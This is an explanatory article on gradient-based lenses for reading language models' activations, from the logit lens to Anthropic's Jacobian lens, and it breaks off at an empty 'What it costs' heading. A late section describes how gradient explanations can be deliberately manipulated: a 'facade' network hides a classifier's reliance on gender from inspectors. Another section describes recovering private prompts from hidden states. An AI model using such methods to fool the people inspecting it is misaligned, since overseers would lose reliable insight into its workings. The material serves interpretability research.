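# Gradient-based methods for reading a language model's internal content, and their limits

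## How a language model's internal state can be read, and where gradients come in

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In between, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers get their meanings from training, not from engineers, and much of interpretability research is about finding out what they encode.

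A lens is an interpretability method that translates an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, called a readout. Some lenses build the translation from gradients, which are derivatives computed by working backwards through the network. The best known of these is the Jacobian lens, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. Within months, other groups had analysed, modified and disputed it, and applied it to other kinds of network. Most of the disagreement is about how much can be concluded from a readout.

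### One prompt, layer by layer

To correctly complete the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris", a person would first think of France, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. France is the intermediate concept, which some papers call a "bridge entity". Prompts like this are useful for testing lenses because the experimenter knows beforehand what the hidden step should be.

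The model used for such a test is nearly always a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 entries. It swaps each token for a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one vector per token position. Part of each layer (attention) carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and part of it works on each position separately. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

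$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes from it. Apply this repeatedly and the vector at any depth turns out to be a running sum, the starting vector plus every contribution so far, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, set out. The running sum is the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

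After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives its token a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The prediction for the next word uses only the vector at the last position, above "is". If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" has the highest logit.

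A natural guess is that the middle layers add a component representing France and later layers look up its capital. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) tested a similar guess on prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated link is Stevie Wonder. The paper checked whether mentioning the singer indirectly increased the model's internal recall of him, and whether stronger recall helped the model use what it had learned about his mother. For certain types of relation, it found the full pathway in more than 80% of prompts. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second.

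A model can also reach the right answer without a middle step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might guess a likely host country without working out the year. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, describes a similar possibility for the champagne prompt, in which "champagne" contributes a general Frenchness, "capital" contributes a general capital-city direction, and the two add up to Paris. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely because of experiments that edit the activations, but the possibility means that a lens that fails to show France is not necessarily faulty.

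### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest and simplest lens skips the remaining layers. Take the residual stream at a middle layer, apply the unembedding matrix as if this were the end of the network, and read off the top tokens:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This method, the logit lens, sets every later layer's contribution to the running sum to zero. It works only to the extent that all layers use the same coordinates, so that the direction for "France" at layer 20 is also roughly the direction that produces the word "France" at the end. This is plausible because layers add to the sum rather than overwrite it, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. A network could rotate its vectors at each layer without losing information and still make the same predictions as a network that doesn't. The logit lens would then return nonsense at every depth but the last.

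Real models drift in roughly this way. Belrose and colleagues compared which directions in the activations vary together at different layers, and found that the pattern changes steadily with the distance between layers and often sharply just before the output. In their worked example on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. On two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. On the champagne prompt, the lens would then return "is" instead of the hidden step.

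Their remedy was the tuned lens. For each layer they fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and apply the unembedding to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ in place of $h_\ell$. With the model frozen, they adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. A decoder trained on human-made labels can learn things the model never did, and training it to match the model's own output instead removes the reward for doing so.

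But the same target makes the lens worse at showing intermediate concepts. On the champagne prompt the final distribution favours "Paris", so the fitting procedure rewards "Paris" at every layer and counts any probability on "France" as error. If a middle activation contains France plus a request for a capital, the lens scores best by outputting "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with an unspoken middle step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The review of their paper attributes this to regression itself, because a fitted map learns what later layers usually compute from the present contents. This doesn't hinder the tuned lens's original purpose, which was to follow a prediction as it takes shape.

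The intermediate answers to a multi-step question do not always become readable at earlier layers than the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by transplanting activations into a second prompt and reading what the model then generated. It found no violations of the expected order on two-step questions like the champagne one, where France should appear before Paris, but it often found them on questions with more steps. On four-step questions in the model Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first link became readable at the subject's token only at layer 5.6. By contrast, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), which studied models trained specifically on such chains, found that shallower layers handled the early links and deeper layers the late ones. The order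 may depend partly on what the model was trained on.

### Derivatives, Jacobians and the backward pass

Gradients offer another way to get from a middle layer's coordinates to the final ones. A toy case shows how. Suppose an activation holds just two numbers: $x$, the strength of "France", and $y$, the strength of "this text calls for a capital city". Suppose also that the remaining layers compute two scores:

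- Paris: $x \times y$
- France: $x - y$

On the champagne prompt let $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. Paris scores 6 and France scores −1. Now raise $x$ by 0.1. Paris goes to 6.3 and France to −0.9, which is a change of 3 and 1 per unit of $x$. These rates are derivatives. Doing the same for $y$ gives 2 and −1. Arranged with one row per output and one column per input, the four rates form the Jacobian:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

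In a real model, the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer has thousands of rows and columns, but it is the same kind of object.

A Jacobian is accurate only for small changes near the point where it is computed. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) emphasise this limit in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. If both toy numbers rise by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts that Paris gains 0.5, and the true gain is 0.51. If both rise by 1, it predicts a gain of 5, and the true gain is 6. The Jacobian also differs from text to text. In a passage that mentions France but doesn't call for a capital, $y$ is 0, so a small increase in $x$ leaves Paris unchanged and raises France by the same amount as $x$.

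Computers find these rates with the chain rule, by multiplying the rates along a path, rather than by nudging. If an earlier layer had produced $x$ by doubling some number $w$, then Paris would change by $3 \times 2 = 6$ per unit of $w$. The backward pass applies this rule from one output number back towards the input, multiplying by each layer's rates in turn. One pass gives the derivatives of that output with respect to every earlier number in the network, so a full Jacobian takes one pass per row.

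### Three jobs for the same calculation

The most common use of the backward pass is training. In training, the output is a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted some text, and the derivatives are with respect to the model's weights. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Attribution keeps the weights fixed and differentiates a particular prediction, say the logit for "Paris", with respect to the vectors of the input tokens. The derivatives indicate how much each token mattered to the prediction, for instance that "champagne" mattered a lot and "the" hardly at all. Plain derivatives are a rough guide, because they measure the effect of a small change to a vector rather than the vector's whole contribution. In the toy case, multiplying the Jacobian by the full activation (2, 3) gives Paris a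 score of 12, double the true value. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient calculation so that the Jacobian reproduces the model's actual prediction almost exactly. The toy equivalent is to treat $y$ as a constant while differentiating, which makes the derivatives for Paris 3 and 0 and gives the correct score of 6.

Decoding matters most for what follows. It multiplies a middle activation by the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to that activation, applies the unembedding, and reads the top tokens. The Jacobian lens uses a Jacobian averaged over many texts. Unlike attribution, decoding can return a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that the matrix comes from derivatives rather than from a decoder trained towards a target. Unlike the logit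 lens, this method does not assume that the middle and final layers share coordinates. The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix is the identity.

The review of Anthropic's paper argues that this method shows France where the tuned lens shows Paris because an infinitesimal nudge to one concept, on an arbitrary prompt, doesn't let the later layers compute its associations, so the concept passes through nearly unchanged. This explanation depends heavily on the prompt being arbitrary. In the toy case, a nudge to "France" on the champagne prompt raises Paris three times as much as it raises France. France comes out alone only in the other passage, where no capital is needed.

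### What a readout might be evidence for

Suppose a lens ranks "France" first halfway through the champagne prompt. A reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that information about France is present in the activation, that the model uses this information to arrive at Paris, or that the model is thinking of France.

The weakest claim is that information is present in a state. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) says a state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent, as heart rate carries information about excitement. The paper separates this from having the information in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before a simple linear decoder could extract it. Since a lens is close to a linear decoder, a hit suggests the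 information is fairly accessible. Controls are still wise, because probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in activations, can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, which is to measure how well the probe does on random labels. A miss is weaker evidence than a hit, because lenses of this type can output only single tokens. A model that splits numbers into digits may well have a direction for twenty-two but no token to match it.

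A model's activations can contain accessible information that plays no part in its answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as setting an upper bound on the information the model could be using. Finding out what the model does use requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found that how well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to whether the model relied on it.

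Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish with various tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout whatever the task. They then replaced the Spanish component of the activation with the French one. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must still have been using the language of the passage for that task, but not through the component that the lens picks out. So a claim that a model uses some information has to specify both the component and the task.

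The claim about thinking comes mostly from Anthropic, whose summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a word in the readout as being "on its mind". The technical paper gives this a functional meaning: the model can report the concept when asked, call it up on instruction, and feed it into many different computations. These are further claims about how the model uses the concept, and experiments can test them one at a time. Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question, which Anthropic says its results don't settle. In a commentary on the work, the consciousness researchers Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite the model's lack of a body and of a lasting episodic memory as reasons for caution about parallels with the human mind.

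## What gradients from a single prompt or a single relation show

The Jacobian lens averages its derivatives over many texts. Several other methods instead differentiate the model on one prompt, or on a few prompts about the same kind of fact. The drawback, as *U-Space* (2026) points out, is that a Jacobian from one prompt reflects that prompt's context as well as the model's general structure. But researchers sometimes want to study that context.

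### What a weight update contains

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) turned the training gradient into words to learn how a model stores a new fact when it is trained on a single sentence.

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $z = xW$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$, which the backward pass supplies. Raising the weight that links input number $a$ to output number $b$ changes $z_b$ at the rate $x_a$, so it changes the loss at the rate $x_a\delta_b$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore a multiplication table of $x$ and $\delta$, known as an outer product. A prompt of $n$ tokens contributes one table per token:

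$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i$$

Every row of one table is a multiple of the same vector $\delta_i$, so the table has rank 1, and a sum of $n$ such tables has rank at most $n$. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer but the last. In the last layer it was 1, because only the final position feeds the prediction. A matrix with millions of entries therefore reduces to a few pairs of vectors, such as ten for a ten-token prompt.

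Katz and colleagues studied the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. Its first matrix expands a vector from the residual stream, typically fourfold, and its second shrinks it back to its original length. The inputs $x_i$ of the first matrix and the backward vectors $\delta_i$ of the second have the right length for the unembedding, so the logit lens can turn them into words.

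At the top of the network, the backward vector is a weighted sum of all the unembedding rows, one per token. Each token's weight is its probability under the model, except that the target's weight is its probability minus 1. For example, an edit might train a model to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". If the model at first gives Paris a probability of 0.01 and Chicago 0.40, the vector includes −0.99 times the Paris row and 0.40 times the Chicago row. The negative weight puts the target at the bottom of the logit lens's ranking, so the researchers read their lists from the bottom up. In GPT-2 small, they found "Paris" at the bottom in most layers, and in some places a related word such as "Macron".

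From this they worked out a two-part account of the update, which they call "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the inputs $x_i$, so that the MLP's neurons respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix subtracts the backward vectors, which moves the MLP's output towards the target word. To test the account, they skipped the backward pass and added the outer product of the last token's input and the target's embedding to one MLP's second matrix. On 1,000 edits of GPT-2 XL, this shortcut did about as well as established editing methods on the edited prompt, but worse than one of them, ROME, at applying the new fact to paraphrases and leaving other facts unchanged.

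The experimenter chose "Paris" as the target and the loss put it into the backward vector, so its appearance in this readout doesn't show that the model already associated Obama with Paris. The readout is evidence about how one update works. That evidence is limited because the derivation ignores normalisation layers and covers a single step of plain gradient descent, whereas real training takes many steps and usually rescales them. Katz and colleagues also found the earliest layers harder to read and left open whether backward vectors use the same coordinates at every depth.

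### One Jacobian per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, differentiated the model's own answer instead of a loss. For the relation "plays the instrument", they took the activation $s$ at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the final-layer vector $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. They replaced all of them with

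$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $s$, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and $b$ is the average of $o - Ws$. The factor $\beta$, set to 2.25 for the model GPT-J, corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate how far the output moves. The formula for countries and capitals, for example, should turn an activation for France into a prediction of Paris.

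They fitted it to 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, and counted how often its top token matched the model's on new subjects. For 48% of the relations, it matched on more than half of the subjects. The logit lens and a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples both did worse, which suggests that the derivatives carry information that eight input-output pairs don't. But for some relations, no linear method they tried worked well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear approximation matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The failures were concentrated in relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

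A match in predictions doesn't show that the model computes its answer in anything like this way. To test this, they inverted $W$ to find the change in $s$ that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", added it to the Miles Davis activation, and let the model continue. On the relations they plotted in detail, this worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with a guitarist's. Edits also tended to succeed on relations where the predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.84. They got that correlation when they chose the layer and other settings to make the edits work, and saw no such strong agreement when they chose the settings to make the predictions match.

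The fitted formula also works as a lens for a single relation, called the attribute lens. It was tested on GPT-J with 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then start the sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first for only 2% of the prompts. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first for 54% and in the top three for 71%, so the true answer was often readable in the activation even when the model was about to write something else.

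Later work has changed how the matrix $W$ is understood. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the fits on the model OLMo 3 7B and again found a wide spread, from 87.5% agreement for countries' capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. They then built a lens that had no access to the relation, using Jacobians from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" with other countries or other people filled in. They measured how highly this lens ranked the model's answer to each specific question. Across 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation-specific formula had worked. They conclude that a relation looks linear mainly when the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent.

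They also tested the terms of the formulas separately. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the capital formula gave the correct capital for 12. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they kept its offset $b$ but replaced the $Ws$ term with the one from the largest-city formula. The offset alone gave none. On this evidence, the offset determines which relation is applied and the Jacobian term provides information about the country, so it would be a mistake to read $W$ as the model's "capital of" operation. The two terms may have different roles in other relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the offset and lost little accuracy on relations between forms of a word, but it didn't test whether the resulting maps had any causal role.

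Rohweder and colleagues report weaknesses in the 0.74 correlation. It fell to 0.43 on GPT-J, and on three of their seven models the plain logit lens predicted the outcome better, though only slightly on one of them. Scoring only the first token of an answer also inflates the scores for some relations. When asked where people studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the usual scoring counts that as a match for anyone whose university's name begins with that word. A name may also fail to identify the intended person. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

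### An exact linear map for one input

Averaging over even eight subjects reduces accuracy. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the journal version of the work on locally linear mappings, removed this error by computing a mapping that holds only for a single input. The method relies on each operation in many current transformers having the form $A(x)\,x$, an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. Golden ran the model, held every $A(x)$ at the value it took, and differentiated only the remaining $x$. Multiplying the resulting Jacobian by the input reproduces the output.

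The Swish function, which some models use inside their MLPs, shows why this works. Swish multiplies a number $x$ by $\text{sigmoid}(x)$, a gate between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The ordinary derivative there is 1.091, because raising $x$ also opens the gate further, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182, which is too high. With the gate frozen the derivative is just 0.881, and multiplying by 2 gives 1.762 exactly. Golden froze two other things in the same way: the scale factor in each normalisation layer, and the attention weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. The output vector then equals a sum over the input tokens,

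$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

with one matrix $J_i^{+}$ per token. On models up to Qwen 3 14B, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far off.

An error this small is a good check on the algebra, but it isn't evidence that the matrices explain the prediction. For any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, infinitely many matrices map $x$ to $y$, including $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$, which anyone can write down without looking inside the model. Golden's matrices are more informative than that one because they follow the model's actual computation, but they treat the gates and attention weights as fixed. If the model completes the champagne prompt correctly because an attention head attended to "champagne", the map includes the effect of that attention but not its cause. The map also applies to only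 one input. Golden notes that the matrices are extremely different a short distance away in the space of input vectors.

The contents of the matrices are better evidence. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength, and a few pairs accounted for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the strongest output directions decoded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The same procedure, applied to the layers of Qwen 3 14B, produced "bridge", "highway" and "exit" from about layer 25, and nothing intelligible in the early layers. It also produced "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait". Golden reads the place names as locations with notable bridges, but with eight words listed per direction, it is easy to find an explanation for most directions.

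Golden also used a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to change the activations on unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B described a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon. This shows that a matrix from one prompt can carry a concept into another, although Golden presents only three examples and calls them pilot results.

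### Scoring the tokens of a prompt

A full Jacobian takes thousands of backward passes. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, need only one pass, because they ask a narrower question: how much could a small change to each input token move the output in one chosen direction? If $y$ is the final hidden vector and $J_t$ its Jacobian with respect to the input vector of token $t$, the token's influence is

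$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

where $v$ is the chosen direction. They propose three choices.

- Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the unembedding row of a particular word, so it measures influence on that word's logit.
- Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the whole probability distribution. This is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix $W_U^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W_U$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities.
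- Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so this measures influence on the model's confidence.

The researchers compared the scopes with two older methods. Input×Gradient multiplies each token's vector by its gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the real input. For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. The table gives the combined score on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context. A more negative score is better.

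| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.10 | −0.67 | −1.71 | −1.39 | −0.64 | −1.43 |
| Input×Gradient | −1.28 | −1.12 | −1.72 | −1.39 | −1.56 | −1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.16 | −1.68 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1.78 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.86 | −1.55 | −1.66 | −1.78 |
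| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.77 | −1.41 | −1.67 | −1.81 |

Fisher Scope equalled or beat both older methods on all six models, on both this task and a German-to-English translation task, where it tied once, with Integrated Gradients on Gemma 3 4B. Its lead over Input×Gradient was usually small. Semantic Scope, the variant closest to ordinary attribution, did worse than Input×Gradient in six of the twelve comparisons. The two scopes that don't use the correct word did best, which is odd because the test scores that word. Liu and colleagues infer that tokens that strongly influence the whole distribution also tend to influence any particular prediction within it.

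The test removes tokens and measures how the output changes, so it supports a claim about what the prediction depends on. It doesn't identify the steps in between, and the model wasn't trained on zero vectors as inputs. The scores can also reflect quirks of the architecture. When the model continued a random walk written out as numbers, Temperature Scope gave the first few tokens raised scores, which the researchers attribute to transformers' tendency to direct spare attention there.

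### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Gradients can also guide a search for the text that produced a given set of activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argued that this text is unique, because different prompts lead to different hidden states, and introduced an algorithm, SIPIT, to find it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant on GPT-2 small. They assume that an attacker has the model and the last-layer vector at every position, but not the text.

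The search goes from left to right. For each position, it starts with an arbitrary input vector, runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus this vector, and measures the squared difference between the resulting hidden state and the true one. It uses the gradient of that difference to adjust the vector, up to 1,000 or 2,000 times. It then tries real tokens, starting with the one nearest to the vector, and keeps the first that reproduces the true hidden state.

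On ten-token prompts from web pages, the search with standard settings recovered 66.9% of prompts without an error. Doubling the number of steps and trying up to 10,000 candidates per position raised this to 97.5%. Since 10,000 is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, recovery in the hardest cases depended partly on checking many candidates. When the search chose the wrong token, the right one was usually near the top of the list. Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together, while the search recovered content words almost perfectly. In a direct comparison, SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 for the search with standard settings.

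The result is serious for privacy, because some systems send activations between computers on the assumption that nobody can read them, but it is weak evidence about a model's reasoning. If the hidden states determine the prompt, they also determine everything that follows from it, including France, the prompt's language and its number of letters, so in that sense they contain all of this information. But no later layer uses these last-layer vectors, and the model only converts them into scores for the next word. The search also needs hundreds of runs of the model per token, so a successful recovery doesn't show that the information is in a form that another layer could use.

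### How gradient explanations can mislead

Two older papers show why researchers test gradient explanations before trusting them. The first, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), examined maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

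Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network the researchers randomised. Its maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. With Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised many layers, because both methods multiply by the input image. However, the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once.

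Later studies refined these results, but the tests are still needed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried with an unmodified backward pass was sensitive to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects where only one determines the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the weight test on newer image models, including a vision transformer. Plain gradients again did well, but the paper cautions that sensitivity to the weights doesn't make a method faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. The history of Guided Backpropagation is a particular reason to test any lens that changes the rules of the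 backward pass, as layer-wise relevance propagation does.

The second warning is that gradients can be deliberately manipulated. A function can be steep almost everywhere even though its value barely changes. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) used this difference in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small "facade" network to give every answer the same score while having very large gradients on an irrelevant word, then merged it with a normal text classifier based on the model BERT. The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of sentiment examples, but the share of examples in which plain gradients ranked the first word as most important rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. The same method could hide a classifier's reliance on gender in telling surgeons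 from physicians.

Integrated Gradients mostly withstood the attack, and its figure rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. Its scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, and the facade contributes little to that change. But when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure for Integrated Gradients rose to 47.8%. The choice of method therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, at least when a model's developer has a reason to mislead the people inspecting it. These experiments targeted scores for input words, so a lens that decodes activations would need to be tested separately.

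Gradients can mislead without any deception or any change in what the model computes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied one weight matrix in an attention head by a constant and divided its partner by the same constant. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but one matrix's gradient shrinks and the other's grows. Kim proved that such rescaling can produce any ranking of a model's attention heads by gradient size. In one test, a pruning program removed 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier. The two sets differed in only four heads, but one pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about the level of guessing.

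The problem affects some uses of gradients more than others. Derivatives with respect to the input depend only on the function that the model computes, so rescaling doesn't change the Jacobian Scopes scores. Derivatives with respect to an activation can change, because a rewritten model may hold the same information at a different scale. If every activation in a layer doubles and the next layer compensates, the Jacobian from that layer halves. The decoding methods multiply the Jacobian by the activation, so the two changes cancel and the decoded words stay the same. But rescaling can change a ranking of layers or directions by gradient size.

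## How the Jacobian lens is built and what it reports

Hernandez and colleagues averaged their Jacobian over eight prompts about one relation, whereas the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages over 1,000 unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues aimed to cancel the influence of any one context and keep the model's general readiness to produce a word.

### From an activation to a ranked list

Take the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to it alters the final-layer vector at the same position and, because attention carries information forward, the final-layer vectors at later positions too. Each pair of a source position $t$ and a target position $t'$ has its own Jacobian. The lens uses their average:

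$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\;t \le t'}\left[\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $y_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$, and $p$ is the text. The average covers source positions, current and later target positions, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. Because the average includes later positions, a concept can score well by making a word more likely to appear several tokens later, even when that word has no chance of coming next.

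This gives one matrix per layer, which stays the same for every text that the lens reads. To read an activation, multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The resulting numbers add up to 1, but they aren't the model's probabilities for the next word. Researchers mostly use them to rank the vocabulary.

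A toy model with two numbers per activation shows what the averaging does. Let the activation be (3, 1). In the final layer, "sun" reads the first number and "moon" reads the second. The logit lens applies this rule directly to the activation, so it returns "sun". Now suppose the remaining layers have different Jacobians in two contexts:

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J = \tfrac{1}{2}(J_1 + J_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

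| Matrix applied to (3, 1) | Sun | Moon | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | 3 | 1 | sun |
| First context | 4 | 3 | sun |
| Second context | −2 | 3 | moon |
| Average (J-lens) | 1 | 3 | moon |

In both contexts, raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "moon" by 1. It raises the score for "sun" by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in the other, so its effects on "sun" average to zero. After normalisation and softmax, the J-lens gives "moon" 71% and "sun" 29%.

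The first context's own Jacobian ranks "sun" first, but the J-lens does not. The lens treats any effect that changes from context to context as noise. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the Jacobians of real models vary.

### Fitting the matrix

Each backward pass in *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, computes one row of the Jacobian for every layer. The code starts each pass from all target positions together, which saves time, but the gradient at each source position is then the sum of its effects on its own and later positions. The code averages these sums over source positions, whereas the formula also averages over target positions.

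If the formula gives every source–target pair equal weight and all texts have the same length, the formula's matrix and the code's matrix differ only by a constant factor. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs, an average of 64.5 per source position, so the entries in the code's matrix are 64.5 times larger. The normalisation step removes this factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

But the formula could also mean averaging over later positions separately for each source position. Compared with that reading, the code gives more weight to early source positions, because the first token has 128 targets and the last has one. It also gives less weight to a token's effect on its own position, 1.6% of the total instead of 4.2%. The code's lens would then put slightly more weight on what the model may output later, and some rankings could change.

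The recipe for open models also skips the first 16 positions of each text, according to the settings of *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*. The first positions are usually skipped because spare attention collects on them. Skipping them removes only an eighth of the text but 23% of the pairs, because they have the most later positions. This probably has little effect on the result, since Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first several tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement. Their lens for that model stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

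### What it costs

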